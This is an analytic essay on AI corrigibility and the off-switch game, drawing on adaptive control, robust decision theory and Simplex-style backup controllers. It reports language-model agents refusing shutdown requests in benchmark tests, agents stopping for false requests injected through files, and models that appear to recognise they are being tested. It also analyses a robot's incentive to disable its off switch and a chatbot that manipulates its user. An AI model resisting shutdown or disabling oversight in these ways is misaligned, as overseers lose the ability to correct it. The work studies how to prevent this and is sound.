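The roll controller's tracking error has a sign, so the adaptation law can adjust the gains in a particular direction without a model of what caused the error. An order to stop is as physical a signal as a roll rate, but the off-switch robot uses it only after inferring what it implies about U. If its model of the human is wrong, the robot can receive the order correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about U.

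The robot could still notice that something is odd. With q = 0.9 and e = 0.4, five stop orders in a row have a probability of about 1.7 percent under its model. In the version of Carey's game with one accidental shutdown order per thousand games, even a single order is that rare. As with a diverging filter, the surprise can be measured, but the updating rule does not use it as evidence against the model as a whole.

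*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) similarly notes that, in Berk–Nash equilibrium, the outside analyst considers that a player's model may be wrong, while the player only optimises within it. An engineer can add a test for surprise to check the model from outside in the same way. Such a test gives less guidance than a tracking error because it doesn't show which way to correct. Five unexpected stop orders suggest that the model is wrong, but not whether the sales are harmful or the owner is confused.

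Adaptive controllers can be unsafe even with a direct error signal. The drifting controller in the Rohrs runs failed by responding to an error it could not remove.

### Too much response and too little

Lost deference is better compared with filter divergence than with the Rohrs instability, mainly because of how strongly each system responds. The infinite-gain operators of Rohrs and colleagues make a controller respond too much, whereas a diverging filter hardly responds at all. The robot that believes e = 0.4 is closer to the filter. A first stop order lowers its confidence in the sale only from 90 to 86 percent. If the robot knew that e was 0.05, the same order would lower its confidence to 32 percent.

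The remedies also work in opposite directions. Dead zones and projection stop a controller from adjusting too far, while added process noise keeps a filter responsive. A designer who borrowed only the first kind of remedy, and so restrained a robot's learning, could make an unresponsive robot even less responsive.

The filter is also an imperfect match. Its gain falls on a schedule independent of the measurements, whereas a robot's prior or human model can be wrong before the first order arrives. The filter keeps receiving measurements after it has effectively stopped using them, so an engineer can compare them with its predictions, but a robot that bypasses its switch can lose that record.

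Anderson's warning in adaptive control that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers may also apply to a human model. A robot that learns how its owner gives orders while obeying those orders has little evidence about how the owner will behave once the robot starts to overrule them. An owner who used to say "stop" casually might then say it only in earnest, which would make the robot's earlier estimate of the owner's error rate too high.

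### What shutdown tests on language models can show

Language-model agents fit this comparison less well, because they have no explicit prior over a person's wishes and no stated error rate for the person's orders. *The Oversight Game* treats deference as a policy that an agent learns from its rewards, whereas in the original game it comes from built-in uncertainty. Learning from rewards is probably closer to how language-model agents acquire deference. If so, a refusal to stop could come from a training habit, a misread instruction or doubts about who sent it, and an observer could not tell which from the refusal alone.

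Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, offer the broadest recent evidence. At various points in records of software tasks, they inserted a request to stop and let the agent respond. It could stop, postpone, refuse or first check the request's digital signature. Seven models gave 63,000 responses across two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and a collection of real developers' sessions. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent in the developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent in all three settings.

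The signature check bears most closely on the human model, because the agent uses it to determine whether an order comes from its operator. In separate runs without the check, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5 percent for Qwen and from zero to 23 percent for Fable 5. This is consistent with the agents giving less weight to orders from a doubtful source. But those runs also lacked the instructions that named a trusted operator, and DeepSeek V4 Pro complied slightly more often in them. Doubt about the source also cannot explain every refusal, because 61 percent of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine.

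A high compliance rate can also conceal poor judgement about which orders to obey. Biyani and colleagues hid a false shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had complied with genuine requests much more often than Qwen, stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never stopped. These runs had no signature check, so an agent that stopped for every request would have passed the test with genuine requests and failed the one with false requests.

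The agents' explanations are at most weak evidence of why they did not comply. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39 percent of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22 percent put the task first. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half gave no reason. Another AI model sorted the explanations into categories, and Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels do not establish what drove the behaviour.

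Thorstad raises further objections to the earlier experiments by Schlatter and colleagues. The experiments used one kind of task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and continuing the task would have caused no significant harm. Biyani and colleagues partly answer the first two objections by testing more tasks and more models. The third still applies because their agents were doing ordinary software work. Their tests also give agents no chance to prevent a shutdown request from being sent, and cover only goals that the agents received in their instructions. Agents may also recognize that they are being tested. When outside AI judges estimated how likely each transcript was to come from a test, their average estimates were about 95 percent or higher for the benchmark transcripts and 79 percent for the developers' sessions.

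Each test delivers only one request, which is the most important gap for the comparison with filters and controllers. An agent that gives orders too little weight might stop at the second or fifth request, as the robot with e = 0.4 does, while an agent that cannot recognise the harm might never stop. A single refusal looks the same in both cases, but repeating the request and varying how reliable its sender appears would help to tell them apart.

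## Whether planning for the worst case restores deference

A robust designer states a set of models and chooses the action whose worst result over that set is best. In the simplest Rohrs run, a designer whose set contained both the first-order model and the plant with the hidden lag would keep the feedback strength K below about 17, without having to know which of the two is real.

A robot could treat its beliefs about its owner in the same way. This can make a confident robot ask before it acts. But depending on what the designer puts in the set, a robot that would have asked may instead act without asking, or switch itself off.

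### Ways to plan for the worst

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard form in 1989, under the name maximin expected utility. The decision-maker holds a set Q of probability distributions instead of a single prior, and chooses the action a that achieves

max over a of [min over P in Q of E_P[U(a)]].

The decision-maker scores each action by the lowest average utility that any distribution in Q assigns to it, then takes the action with the highest score.

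Engineers use a similar rule for tasks with many steps. A Markov decision process is a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. In the robust version, the planner knows those chances only to within some tolerance, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case return within that tolerance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) traces this version to two papers from 2005.

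Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into economics, replaced the fixed set with a penalty. They start from one reference model and consider every alternative, but add a cost for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. With a weight t on that cost, the minimum over all alternatives has a simple formula,

−t·log E[exp(−U/t)],

where the average uses the reference model. A very large t gives ordinary expected utility, and as t approaches zero only the worst possible outcome counts.

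Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested something like planning for the worst case at the end of their paper on the off-switch game. They proposed looking for robot policies that are "robust to a class of policies for H", where H is the human.

### The worst case in the car sale

None of these works applies the rules to the off-switch game, so the calculations below are new. In the simplified car sale, let q be the chance that the sale is good and e the owner's error rate. Selling is then worth 10(2q − 1), asking is worth 10(q − e) and switching off is worth 0. Suppose the robot knows only a lower limit for q and an upper limit for e.

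| Lowest q | Highest e | Worst value: sell, ask, switch off | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 4, 5, 0 | Asks |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 4, 3, 0 | Sells |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −4, −1, 0 | Switches itself off |

Raising the highest e from 0.2 to 0.4 does not change the value of selling but lowers the value of asking by 2, so the robot stops asking. Lowering q to 0.3 then makes selling look harmful, but the robot does not trust its owner enough to ask, so it shuts down.

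Selling and asking both have their worst value at the lowest q and the highest e, so the robot behaves exactly like an ordinary robot that is certain of those two numbers. It still asks only if it thinks it is more likely than the owner to be wrong. Worst-case planning only makes both estimates more pessimistic. Doubt about the sale makes asking more attractive relative to selling, and doubt about the owner makes it less attractive.

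Widening a designer's best guesses into ranges makes asking more attractive relative to selling only when the range for q is wider than the range for e. With best guesses of q = 0.8 and e = 0.18, asking is worth 6.2 and selling 6, so an ordinary robot asks. If q can instead lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 and e anywhere from 0 to 0.36, the worst-case values are 3.4 for asking and 4 for selling, so the cautious robot sells the car without asking its owner.

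The suggestion by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does worse still if it means planning for the worst human in a class. The human's answer does not affect the value of selling or of switching off, so assuming the worst human policy can only lower the value of asking. In the one-shot game, a robot that plans this way asks only when an ordinary robot would ask under every human model in the class.

A perfectly rational owner is the exception. Asking such an owner is never worse than the alternatives, whatever U turns out to be, so the theorem about rational humans holds for any set of priors.

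### A penalty in place of a set

The penalty rule is kinder to deference. Take q = 0.9, e = 0.15 and t = 10. By expected utility, selling is worth 8 and asking 7.5, so an ordinary robot sells. Under the penalty rule, the value of selling is

−10·log[0.9·exp(−1) + 0.1·exp(1)] ≈ 5.1.

Asking leads to +10 with probability 0.765, to −10 with probability 0.015 and to 0 otherwise. The same formula values asking at about 6.1, so the robot asks. The formula lowers the value of selling more than that of asking because selling carries a much larger chance of losing 10. In the alternative model that sets the value of selling, the chance of a good sale is 55 percent instead of 90.

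A less reliable owner reverses the result again. At e = 0.45 the value of asking falls to 2.7, and the robot sells. Rearranging the formula shows that it prefers asking to selling when

e/(1 − e) < exp(10/t)·(1 − q)/q.

Without the exponential factor, this is the ordinary rule. At t = 10 the factor is about 2.7, which raises the error rate the robot tolerates from 10 percent to 23 percent.

Asking also has to beat switching off, and the factor has the opposite effect here. The robot asks only if e/(1 − e) is below exp(−10/t)·q/(1 − q). With e = 0.15, the robot sells if t is above about 22, asks if t is between 2.5 and 22, and switches itself off if t is lower. The range for asking is wide enough for a designer to aim at comfortably. With e = 0.45, it shrinks to between 4.2 and 5.0, and if the owner is wrong half the time, no value of t will make the robot ask.

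### Before and after an order arrives

Neth raises a different objection, that agents sometimes refuse free information if they give special weight to the worst case or hold sets of probabilities. This matters because the argument for deference relies on the robot choosing to learn what the owner thinks.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) gives an example of how a set of probabilities can have this effect. An agent knows the exact probability that Y is true but has no idea how Y relates to a second fact, X. Once the agent learns whether X is true, Y could have any probability from 0 to 1, whichever way X turned out. Statisticians call this dilation. If the original probability was 0.9, the agent would have been right 90 percent of the time by ignoring X, but an agent that plans for the worst case tosses a coin to pick its answer.

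The owner's answer can do the same to a robot that is 90 percent sure the sale is good and knows nothing about e. Either an order to stop or permission to go ahead might come from an owner who is always right or from one who is always wrong. A maximin robot that reconsiders after the answer will therefore switch itself off whichever answer it gets, for a payoff of 0. Selling at once is worth 8, so the robot prefers to sell without hearing the answer.

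With a narrower range for e, the robot's willingness to defer changes when it receives an order. Let q be 0.7 and let e lie between 0.05 and 0.4. Before any order, the worst case is an owner who errs 40 percent of the time, so the robot prefers selling (worth 4) to asking (worth 3). If the owner then says "stop" without being asked, the worst case becomes an owner who is right 95 percent of the time, because the more reliable the owner is, the more likely it is that the sale is bad. On that assumption, the sale has an 11 percent chance of being good and selling is worth −7.8, so the robot stops. An ordinary robot that put e at 0.4 would still give the sale a 61 percent chance of being good and would carry on.

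The best argument for worst-case planning is probably that a robot using it stops after a single order, when a Bayesian robot with a low opinion of its owner would carry on. Unfortunately, the robot can anticipate the order. Disabling the switch in advance has a worst-case value of 4, and leaving it working has a worst-case value of 3, so the robot would give up as much as 1 unit of value to prevent any order from reaching it. Soares and colleagues wanted a correctable machine to have no such incentive.

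Economists call such a reversal dynamic inconsistency. Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, notes that it can come from the choice of updating rule. The robot here updates every distribution in its set separately and then looks for the new worst case.

The robot could instead commit beforehand to a plan that specifies its response to each answer. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) values information this way for a maximin decision-maker, who chooses the plan with the best worst-case result. Having information can never hurt, since a plan may ignore it. But in the car sale, the best plan is to sell regardless of the owner's reply. If the robot is free to disregard orders, committing to a plan removes its reason to block the switch, but the robot also stops obeying.

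One could avoid building ambiguity-averse agents. Neth credits a referee with this reply and answers that many people are averse to risk and ambiguity themselves, and might want an assistant to share their caution. Benavoli and colleagues reject the premise that uncertain machines need sets of probabilities, because an ordinary Bayesian learner can model a person whose preferences are incomplete. They still have to handle sets of payoffs, because deferring yields two possible payoffs when a person cannot tell two options apart. A robot that counts the lower payoff defers in fewer cases than one that counts the higher.

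### Who chooses the set

In the car sale, the robot asks if its designer puts the highest e at 0.2 but not if the designer puts it at 0.4, and the maximin rule doesn't determine which figure is right. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) points out that the size of the set reflects both how little the decision-maker knows and how cautious they are. Two designers with the same evidence about an owner can therefore build robots that behave differently, and we can't tell from the set alone whether it is wide because the designer knew little or because they were cautious.

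Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that uses data to choose which models to consider. It ranks its models by posterior probability, adds them in that order until their combined probability reaches a set fraction, such as 95 percent, and plans for the worst of them. The designer picks only the fraction, but the prior still influences which models are included. Suppose the robot's two hypotheses are that the sale is good and that it is bad, and it is 97 percent sure of the first. That hypothesis alone exceeds 95 percent, so the robot leaves the harmful sale out of its worst case. A robot that begins 99.9 percent sure would need a fraction above 99.9 percent to include it.

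Cohen and Hutter make a similar objection to robust Markov decision processes. The planner must know the transition probabilities to within its tolerance in every state, including the disastrous states, which it would have to visit to measure their probabilities.

Making the set very wide avoids leaving out possibilities but makes the robot less useful. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst value of selling is −10 and the worst value of asking is −10e, so the robot prefers to switch itself off unless its owner never errs. Cheng observes that ambiguity-averse people lean towards "safer" actions, and in the off-switch game the safest action is switching off, because asking is only as safe as the owner is reliable. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did learning agents more harm than good.

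How much this matters depends on the job. A household can tolerate a robot that sells too few cars, and its owner can narrow the set later. But the game assigns a value of zero to being off, and a machine halfway through a dangerous task may have no equally harmless option.

### A harm outside every model considered

Worst-case planning can correct only some kinds of wrong belief, and the sign error in Carey's robot is not one of them, because the robot can be only as pessimistic as its models allow. Under its faulty formula, even the worst case of the risky action scores higher than the safe action, so the robot takes the risky action.

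Adding the correct formula to the set changes this, even if the designers think it has one chance in a million of being right. Under that formula, the risky action is worth nearly −50 after an order to take the safe one, and maximin doesn't weight formulas by their probability, so the robot obeys. It also remains useful, because an order to take the risky action makes that action look good under both formulas. A Bayesian robot could still disregard an order if it gave the correct formula too small a probability.

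Planning for the worst case makes up for a badly wrong weight, an advantage over expected utility, but it does not make up for a missing hypothesis. Designers can't solve this by adding every formula they can write down, because some formula makes any given action a catastrophe, and a robot with all of them in its set would do nothing.

### Doubting the machine but not the human

Two designs do more to restore deference by applying pessimism unevenly. Cohen and Hutter's agent can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a program known to be safe. It scores its own plan by the worst case among its leading models. To score the mentor, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its posterior, instead of taking the worst case. It defers if the mentor's score exceeds its own by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is the lowest possible reward.

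The same lopsided comparison restores deference in the car sale. With q between 0.7 and 0.9 and e between 0 and 0.36, the cautious robot sold the car because it allowed for error in its owner's judgment as well as its own. If it instead scores selling at its worst-case value of 4 and asking at its best-guess value of 6.2, it asks. This result depends on the designer's decision to judge the human's reliability less cautiously than the robot's.

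*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) goes further and leaves the mentor's reliability out of the safety rule. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain by trying something new and could, according to its prior, lose a lot. A mentor chooses the next action whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan is −1 or lower. With L = 999, a 0.2 percent chance that the reward will be −L from now on is enough to make the agent defer. Because the rule uses no estimate of the mentor's error rate, it still applies when the agent has a low opinion of people.

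Strictly speaking, this is expected utility with a gloomy prior. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast it with maximin over several priors. They prove two things about it:

- The agent performs about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps. To learn from the mentors, it also hands over control at random, with a probability of t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000.
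- If a program of K bits can recognise some kind of event, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for a certain constant C, the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause that event. A mentor would have to cause it first.

The safety theorem offers some protection against Carey's sign error, although Ebtekar and Cohen do not discuss that case. A short program can recognise the event "taking the risky action after an order to take the safe one", and a sensible mentor would never cause it. With a large enough L, the agent would not cause it either, even if nobody had anticipated the sign error. The protection comes from a prior that mixes all computable environments, including some in which any unprecedented act leads to disaster.

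The agent gives up some autonomy for safety. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L that the theorem requires, and the proven upper limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve valuable things that its mentors cannot. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, if engineers can verify that those mentors are safe.

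The theorems assume that the true environment is in the mixture, but no computer can exactly evaluate a mixture broad enough to make that plausible. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate such a mixture, and they call for experiments. The safety result also assumes that the mentors never cause the bad event themselves. Neth doubts that designers can hard-wire this sort of trust, since a machine that assumed people never send misleading signals would do badly at tasks such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. But here only the rule for handing over control relies on that trust, so the agent can still model people accurately for other purposes.

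Other recent work on assistance games, which include the off-switch game, pursues different kinds of robustness. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change in every round and measures how well the human and assistant do together by their regret, roughly the reward they miss. That addresses changing preferences, whereas the car sale depends on how reliably the owner expresses them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still assume a prior that both players know.

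Ebtekar and Cohen leave open a problem that pessimism about rewards, however strong, does not obviously solve. Their agent plans as if it would never have to yield, and it might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

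## Limits on learning, deliberate probing and fixed overrides

Planning for the worst case changes how a robot acts on its beliefs. The other repairs to adaptive controllers limit what the controller can learn, vary its input or slow its changes. The papers on those repairs do not apply them to off switches, so the applications and car-sale calculations below are new. As before, a sale is worth +10 or −10, the robot thinks the sale is good with probability q, and it asks the owner when 1 − q is greater than the owner's error rate e.

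### A floor on the robot's doubt

Projection stops a controller's gain at a fixed limit. In the car sale, the designer could set a floor d, so that no evidence can push the robot's probability of a bad sale below d. Leakage produces a floor indirectly. After each sale, the robot mixes its belief with a fixed reference belief. If the reference has a weight of 0.1 and puts the chance of a bad sale at 50 percent, the robot's estimate cannot fall below 5 percent. A Bayesian would update in the same way if the owner's wishes had a 10 percent chance of being redrawn from the reference belief before each sale. This leakage therefore resembles the process noise that keeps a Kalman filter responsive.

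The table shows what a robot does when its evidence makes it 99 percent sure that the sale is good.

| Error rate it expects from the owner | No floor | Floor of 0.1 | Floor of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| 5% | Sells | Asks | Asks |
| 40% | Sells | Sells | Asks |
| 50% | Sells | Sells | Sells |

Once the floor binds, the robot asks the owner only if it expects the owner's error rate to be below d. The same condition determines whether a single uninvited order to stop would change its decision. A floor therefore corrects an overconfident robot, but not one that expects its owner to err at a rate of d or more. Raising the floor above 0.5 would not help in the last row, because the robot would then expect the sale to do harm and would switch itself off.

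The designer could also cap the robot's estimate of its owner's error rate at some value below d. The robot would then ask before every sale, and its learning would affect only which sales it proposed. To set both limits, the designer needs a rough idea of how often owners err, much as projection in a controller requires a rough idea of the correct gains. The limits also reduce earnings when the robot's confidence is justified. If the robot is right 99 percent of the time and the owner 95 percent, asking earns 9.4 per sale and selling without asking earns 9.8.

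A floor also requires the prior to include a harmful outcome. If the prior contains only +10 and +2, the designer has to add a bad outcome for the robot to hold at 5 percent probability, and decide how bad it is. A robot that could rewrite its own program might also calculate that it would do better without the floor. This is the reverse of the problem of protected learning rules in the Arbital article, because here the designer wants to keep a rule that the robot has reason to remove. Leakage avoids this problem if the robot really believes that its owner's wishes may change.

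### Questions on a schedule

A robot that bypasses its owner may never receive the answers that would correct it. Under scheduled deferral, an idea suggested by persistent excitation, the robot asks about some share of its decisions whatever it believes. The robot that is 90 percent sure the sales are good and thinks its owner errs 40 percent of the time needs five refusals before it defers of its own accord. If it asks about every tenth sale when all of them are in fact bad, the fifth refusal comes at the fiftieth sale, after it has made 45 bad sales.

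Asking more often at the start is much cheaper. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands over control at step t with probability t^(−1/3). At that rate, the robot would on average have asked five questions by about the eighth sale. But its questions later become rare, so it is slow to notice changes in the owner's wishes.

The robot cannot tell whether the sales are bad or the owner is unreliable by asking more questions about the same kind of sale. It has to vary its questions and include some whose answers it already knows, such as whether to accept an offer for the car at a tenth of its value. If the owner's error rate is either 5 percent or 40 percent, each correct answer multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 0.95/0.6, and ten correct answers multiply them by about 99. This works only if the owner is as careful with a real offer as with an absurd one, and it does not help a robot that has no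 hypothesis in which the sale does harm.

The nearest published support comes from Bobu and colleagues, who concluded in 2020 that a robot with a flexible model needs many varied inputs from people to discover that the model is wrong. They left open how a robot should ask for varied inputs.

Scheduled deferral can also prevent harm whether or not the robot learns from it. The owner decides on the scheduled turns, so even a robot that draws the wrong conclusion from every answer does no harm on those turns that the owner would have stopped. Regular shutdown drills would extend this protection to orders that rarely come up in ordinary use.

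### Autonomy in small steps

In safe switching, an engineer changes a controller only after checking the next one. This suggests granting a machine autonomy over one kind of decision at a time. *The Oversight Game* models an AI agent that either acts or asks in each situation, while a person either trusts it or oversees it. The paper proves that if changing from asking to acting in a single situation raises the agent's payoff, the change cannot lower the person's.

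The proof assumes that the game has a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. If the agent gains by changing its policy, the potential therefore rises too, and the potential is part of the person's payoff. The rest of the person's payoff depends on the agent's policy, so the proof also assumes that asking is a burden, which keeps this part from cancelling the gain. The paper treats both assumptions as specifications that the interface designer has to meet.

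The theorem therefore gives no protection against Carey's sign error, which makes a loss for the human look like a gain. The paper also excludes overrides to study incentives alone, so no one can intervene unless the agent asks. In one of its simulations, an agent learned to ask near lava, and the overseer kept it safe by choosing at random among the moves that avoided immediate danger. The main test, on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, used two language models with 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as the human. Neither test measured how real people's mistakes would affect the result.

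A designer could instead extend the robot's autonomy based on its record. If the owner errs 5 percent of the time, the designer needs 59 correct proposals in a row to be 95 percent confident that the robot errs less often, and 299 if the owner errs 1 percent of the time. Someone other than the owner has to judge which proposals were correct. A fault that appears once in 1,000 decisions would still go unseen in 59 trials 94 percent of the time, so the owner has to be able to withdraw the autonomy later. Anderson's warning applies here too, since a robot's record while it was asking may be a poor guide to how it behaves when nobody checks.

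### Orders the robot cannot explain

A dead zone stops a controller from adapting when a disturbance could explain the error. The equivalent for a robot that takes orders is to stop learning when its model cannot explain an order, but the robot still has to decide whether to obey.

The robot arm that Bobu and colleagues built in 2018 mostly continues with its own plan, to prevent what they call unintended learning. For example, a person might push the arm away from their body and accidentally lower it too. If the robot's model includes height above the table but not distance from people, it will wrongly learn to carry things lower.

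To detect such cases, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. If the person pushed much harder than that, most of the effort probably served some other purpose. The estimate is

β̂ = k / [2·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. (A large β here means an efficient person, the reverse of its meaning in the off-switch game.) The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a known feature. It learns normally if that probability is near one and keeps its old objective if it is near zero.

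Bobu and colleagues first recorded pushes from 12 people to find out which values of β̂ to expect. They then asked another 12 people to correct an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each fault appeared in two tasks, and the robot's model included the relevant feature in only one of them. Participants saw the path they were to teach, and each used both the cautious learning rule and an ordinary one.

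The cautious rule reduced errors when the feature was missing and led participants to report less unintended learning. They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is reasonable because the method keeps the robot from learning something wrong but does not teach it what they want.

Two details limit what this means for off switches. A push moves the arm while it lasts, however the robot interprets it, and the person can push again, but a robot that treats a spoken order to stop as noise carries on. The test for an unexplained order can also give false alarms. In the 2020 experiments, Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep a cup close to the table. By the robot's formula, the best path dropped straight to the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Their demonstrations therefore looked erratic even though the robot's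 model included the right feature, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify their aim clearly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act.

The alternative is to stop learning and obey, as the robot of Milli and colleagues does after failing its burn-in test. Suppose a robot obeys whenever its model assigns the orders so far a probability below 1 percent. In the model used by Carey's robot with the sign error, a shutdown order comes about once in a thousand games, so that robot would shut down at the first one, whereas a robot that treated improbable orders as noise would never shut down.

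The obedient version does less for the robot that thinks its owner errs 40 percent of the time. Because this robot expects erratic orders, a run of refusals becomes that improbable under its model only at the sixth refusal, one later than ordinary updating would have made it defer. Obeying strange orders also gives power to anyone who can send one, such as a child or someone who writes a false shutdown request, so the robot needs a reliable way to identify its owner.

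The robot could combine these two kinds of dead zone by carrying out an unexplained order to stop but leaving its objective unchanged. This would keep the benefit that Bobu and colleagues wanted while still letting the order take effect, but their experiments did not test it.

### Backup controllers

Unlike the remedies so far, a hard override does not rely on the robot's own reasoning. Engineers have long used something similar in safety-critical systems. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis supervised by the computer scientist Lui Sha, traces the idea to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The paper describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, now known as the Simplex architecture.

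In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates this with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or alter items, and then check that the result is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the system is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

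Controllers need a different check because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. The Simplex architecture rejects any command that would take the plant out of the states from which the simple controller could keep it stable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary controller could take over.

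A backup would also have prevented the failure in the Rohrs simulations, where the starting gains were stable if left unchanged. But monitoring only the output would have shown the error shrinking until shortly before the failure. The designer would have had to know enough about the hidden lag to set a limit on the gain, or to switch as soon as the oscillation began.

For the guarantee to hold, Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have allowed for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the safety controller and the module that decides when to switch must run in every control cycle, so a crash in the operating system beneath them can make the plant unsafe. Sha's group proposed putting the simple part directly into hardware to avoid this.

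Some newer designs do not need a verified backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that store the last trajectory known to be safe and can return to it at any time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft never collided, even though neural networks sometimes gave them unsafe commands.

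Caution limits performance here too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that the complex controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can certify the region from which the backup can recover. Its method enlarges the certified region by preparing several backups and switching between them.

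Carey's small verified shutdown module follows the same principle, but a household robot has no equivalent of the stability margin. Sensors can measure an aircraft's speed and angle, but no instrument can measure whether the owner will regret a sale. The owner therefore has to act as the monitor, and the guarantee depends on how well they do it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt state exactly what that requires. They call a machine shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

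- Obedience: if the person requests shutdown, the machine and anything it has built shut down.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse on average than stopping. The machine has to make sure that this holds, for instance by not deceiving them.
- Caution: shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

They prove that such a machine gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the machine to stop and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the machine always shut down, and the caution condition requires that value to be at least zero. Without this condition, a machine could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

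Neither the machine's prior nor its human model appears in the proof, so an error in either does no damage as long as the three conditions hold. Carey and Everitt also show that obedience and vigilance are exactly what is needed to keep people in control if their wishes change, provided the change doesn't make them less vigilant. Correctly guessing what people want is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says, yet still shuts down whenever it should. If the user wanted obedience instead, the user would be better off without that chatbot.

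The weak point is the requirement that vigilance hold with probability one. The car sale example suggests that smaller lapses need not be disastrous. A robot that always asks and obeys earns 10(q − e) on average, which is positive as long as the owner's error rate, e, is lower than the share of good sales, q. But that calculation assumes losses are no larger than gains, and one missed catastrophe could outweigh many good sales.

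Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises any chosen goal subject to the three conditions. It works whenever some policy satisfies them, but two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, depend on the person's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could simply tell the machine to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate the conditions, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person and favouring actions with small or reversible effects. They also note that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could itself be dangerous.

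### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes waiting for permission valuable in itself. The machine adds up five scores, for deference, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting irreversible impact and doing its task. The weights decrease in that order, by so much that a gain on a lower-weighted score cannot make up for a loss on a higher-weighted one.

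In the car sale, the task score lies between −10 and +10. Weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the impact score can take its full range. Deference has the weight of 43 and scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting, so acting without permission lowers the weighted total by 2 × 43 = 86. The robot could gain at most 85 from truthfulness, impact and the task together. It therefore waits whatever it believes about the sale or its owner, which is Nayebi's first theorem. A wrong prior or human model no longer matters, because the reason to wait does not depend on what the robot might learn from the answer.

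The theorem proves only that the machine waits for the human's decision. The rules of the game ensure that the decision is then carried out, so the result assumes a working switch. It also assumes that the machine computes its scores correctly. A sign error in the deference score would make it never ask. Another theorem allows for learned scores and gives an upper bound on the chance of a violation that is proportional to the error. But the bound uses the largest error in the total score over every possible history, and a large error in a rare situation could easily go undetected in data from ordinary use.

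The extension to many steps is much weaker. Nayebi's inequalities imply that its conditions can all hold only if the discount factor, the weight the machine gives to a reward one step later, is below 1/11, though the paper does not derive this bound. A machine that plans even a few steps ahead would value later rewards far more than that. The multi-step guarantee that people benefit also requires that the average task payoff never fall below the largest possible payoff, so it applies in almost no cases.

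### Goals that accept correction

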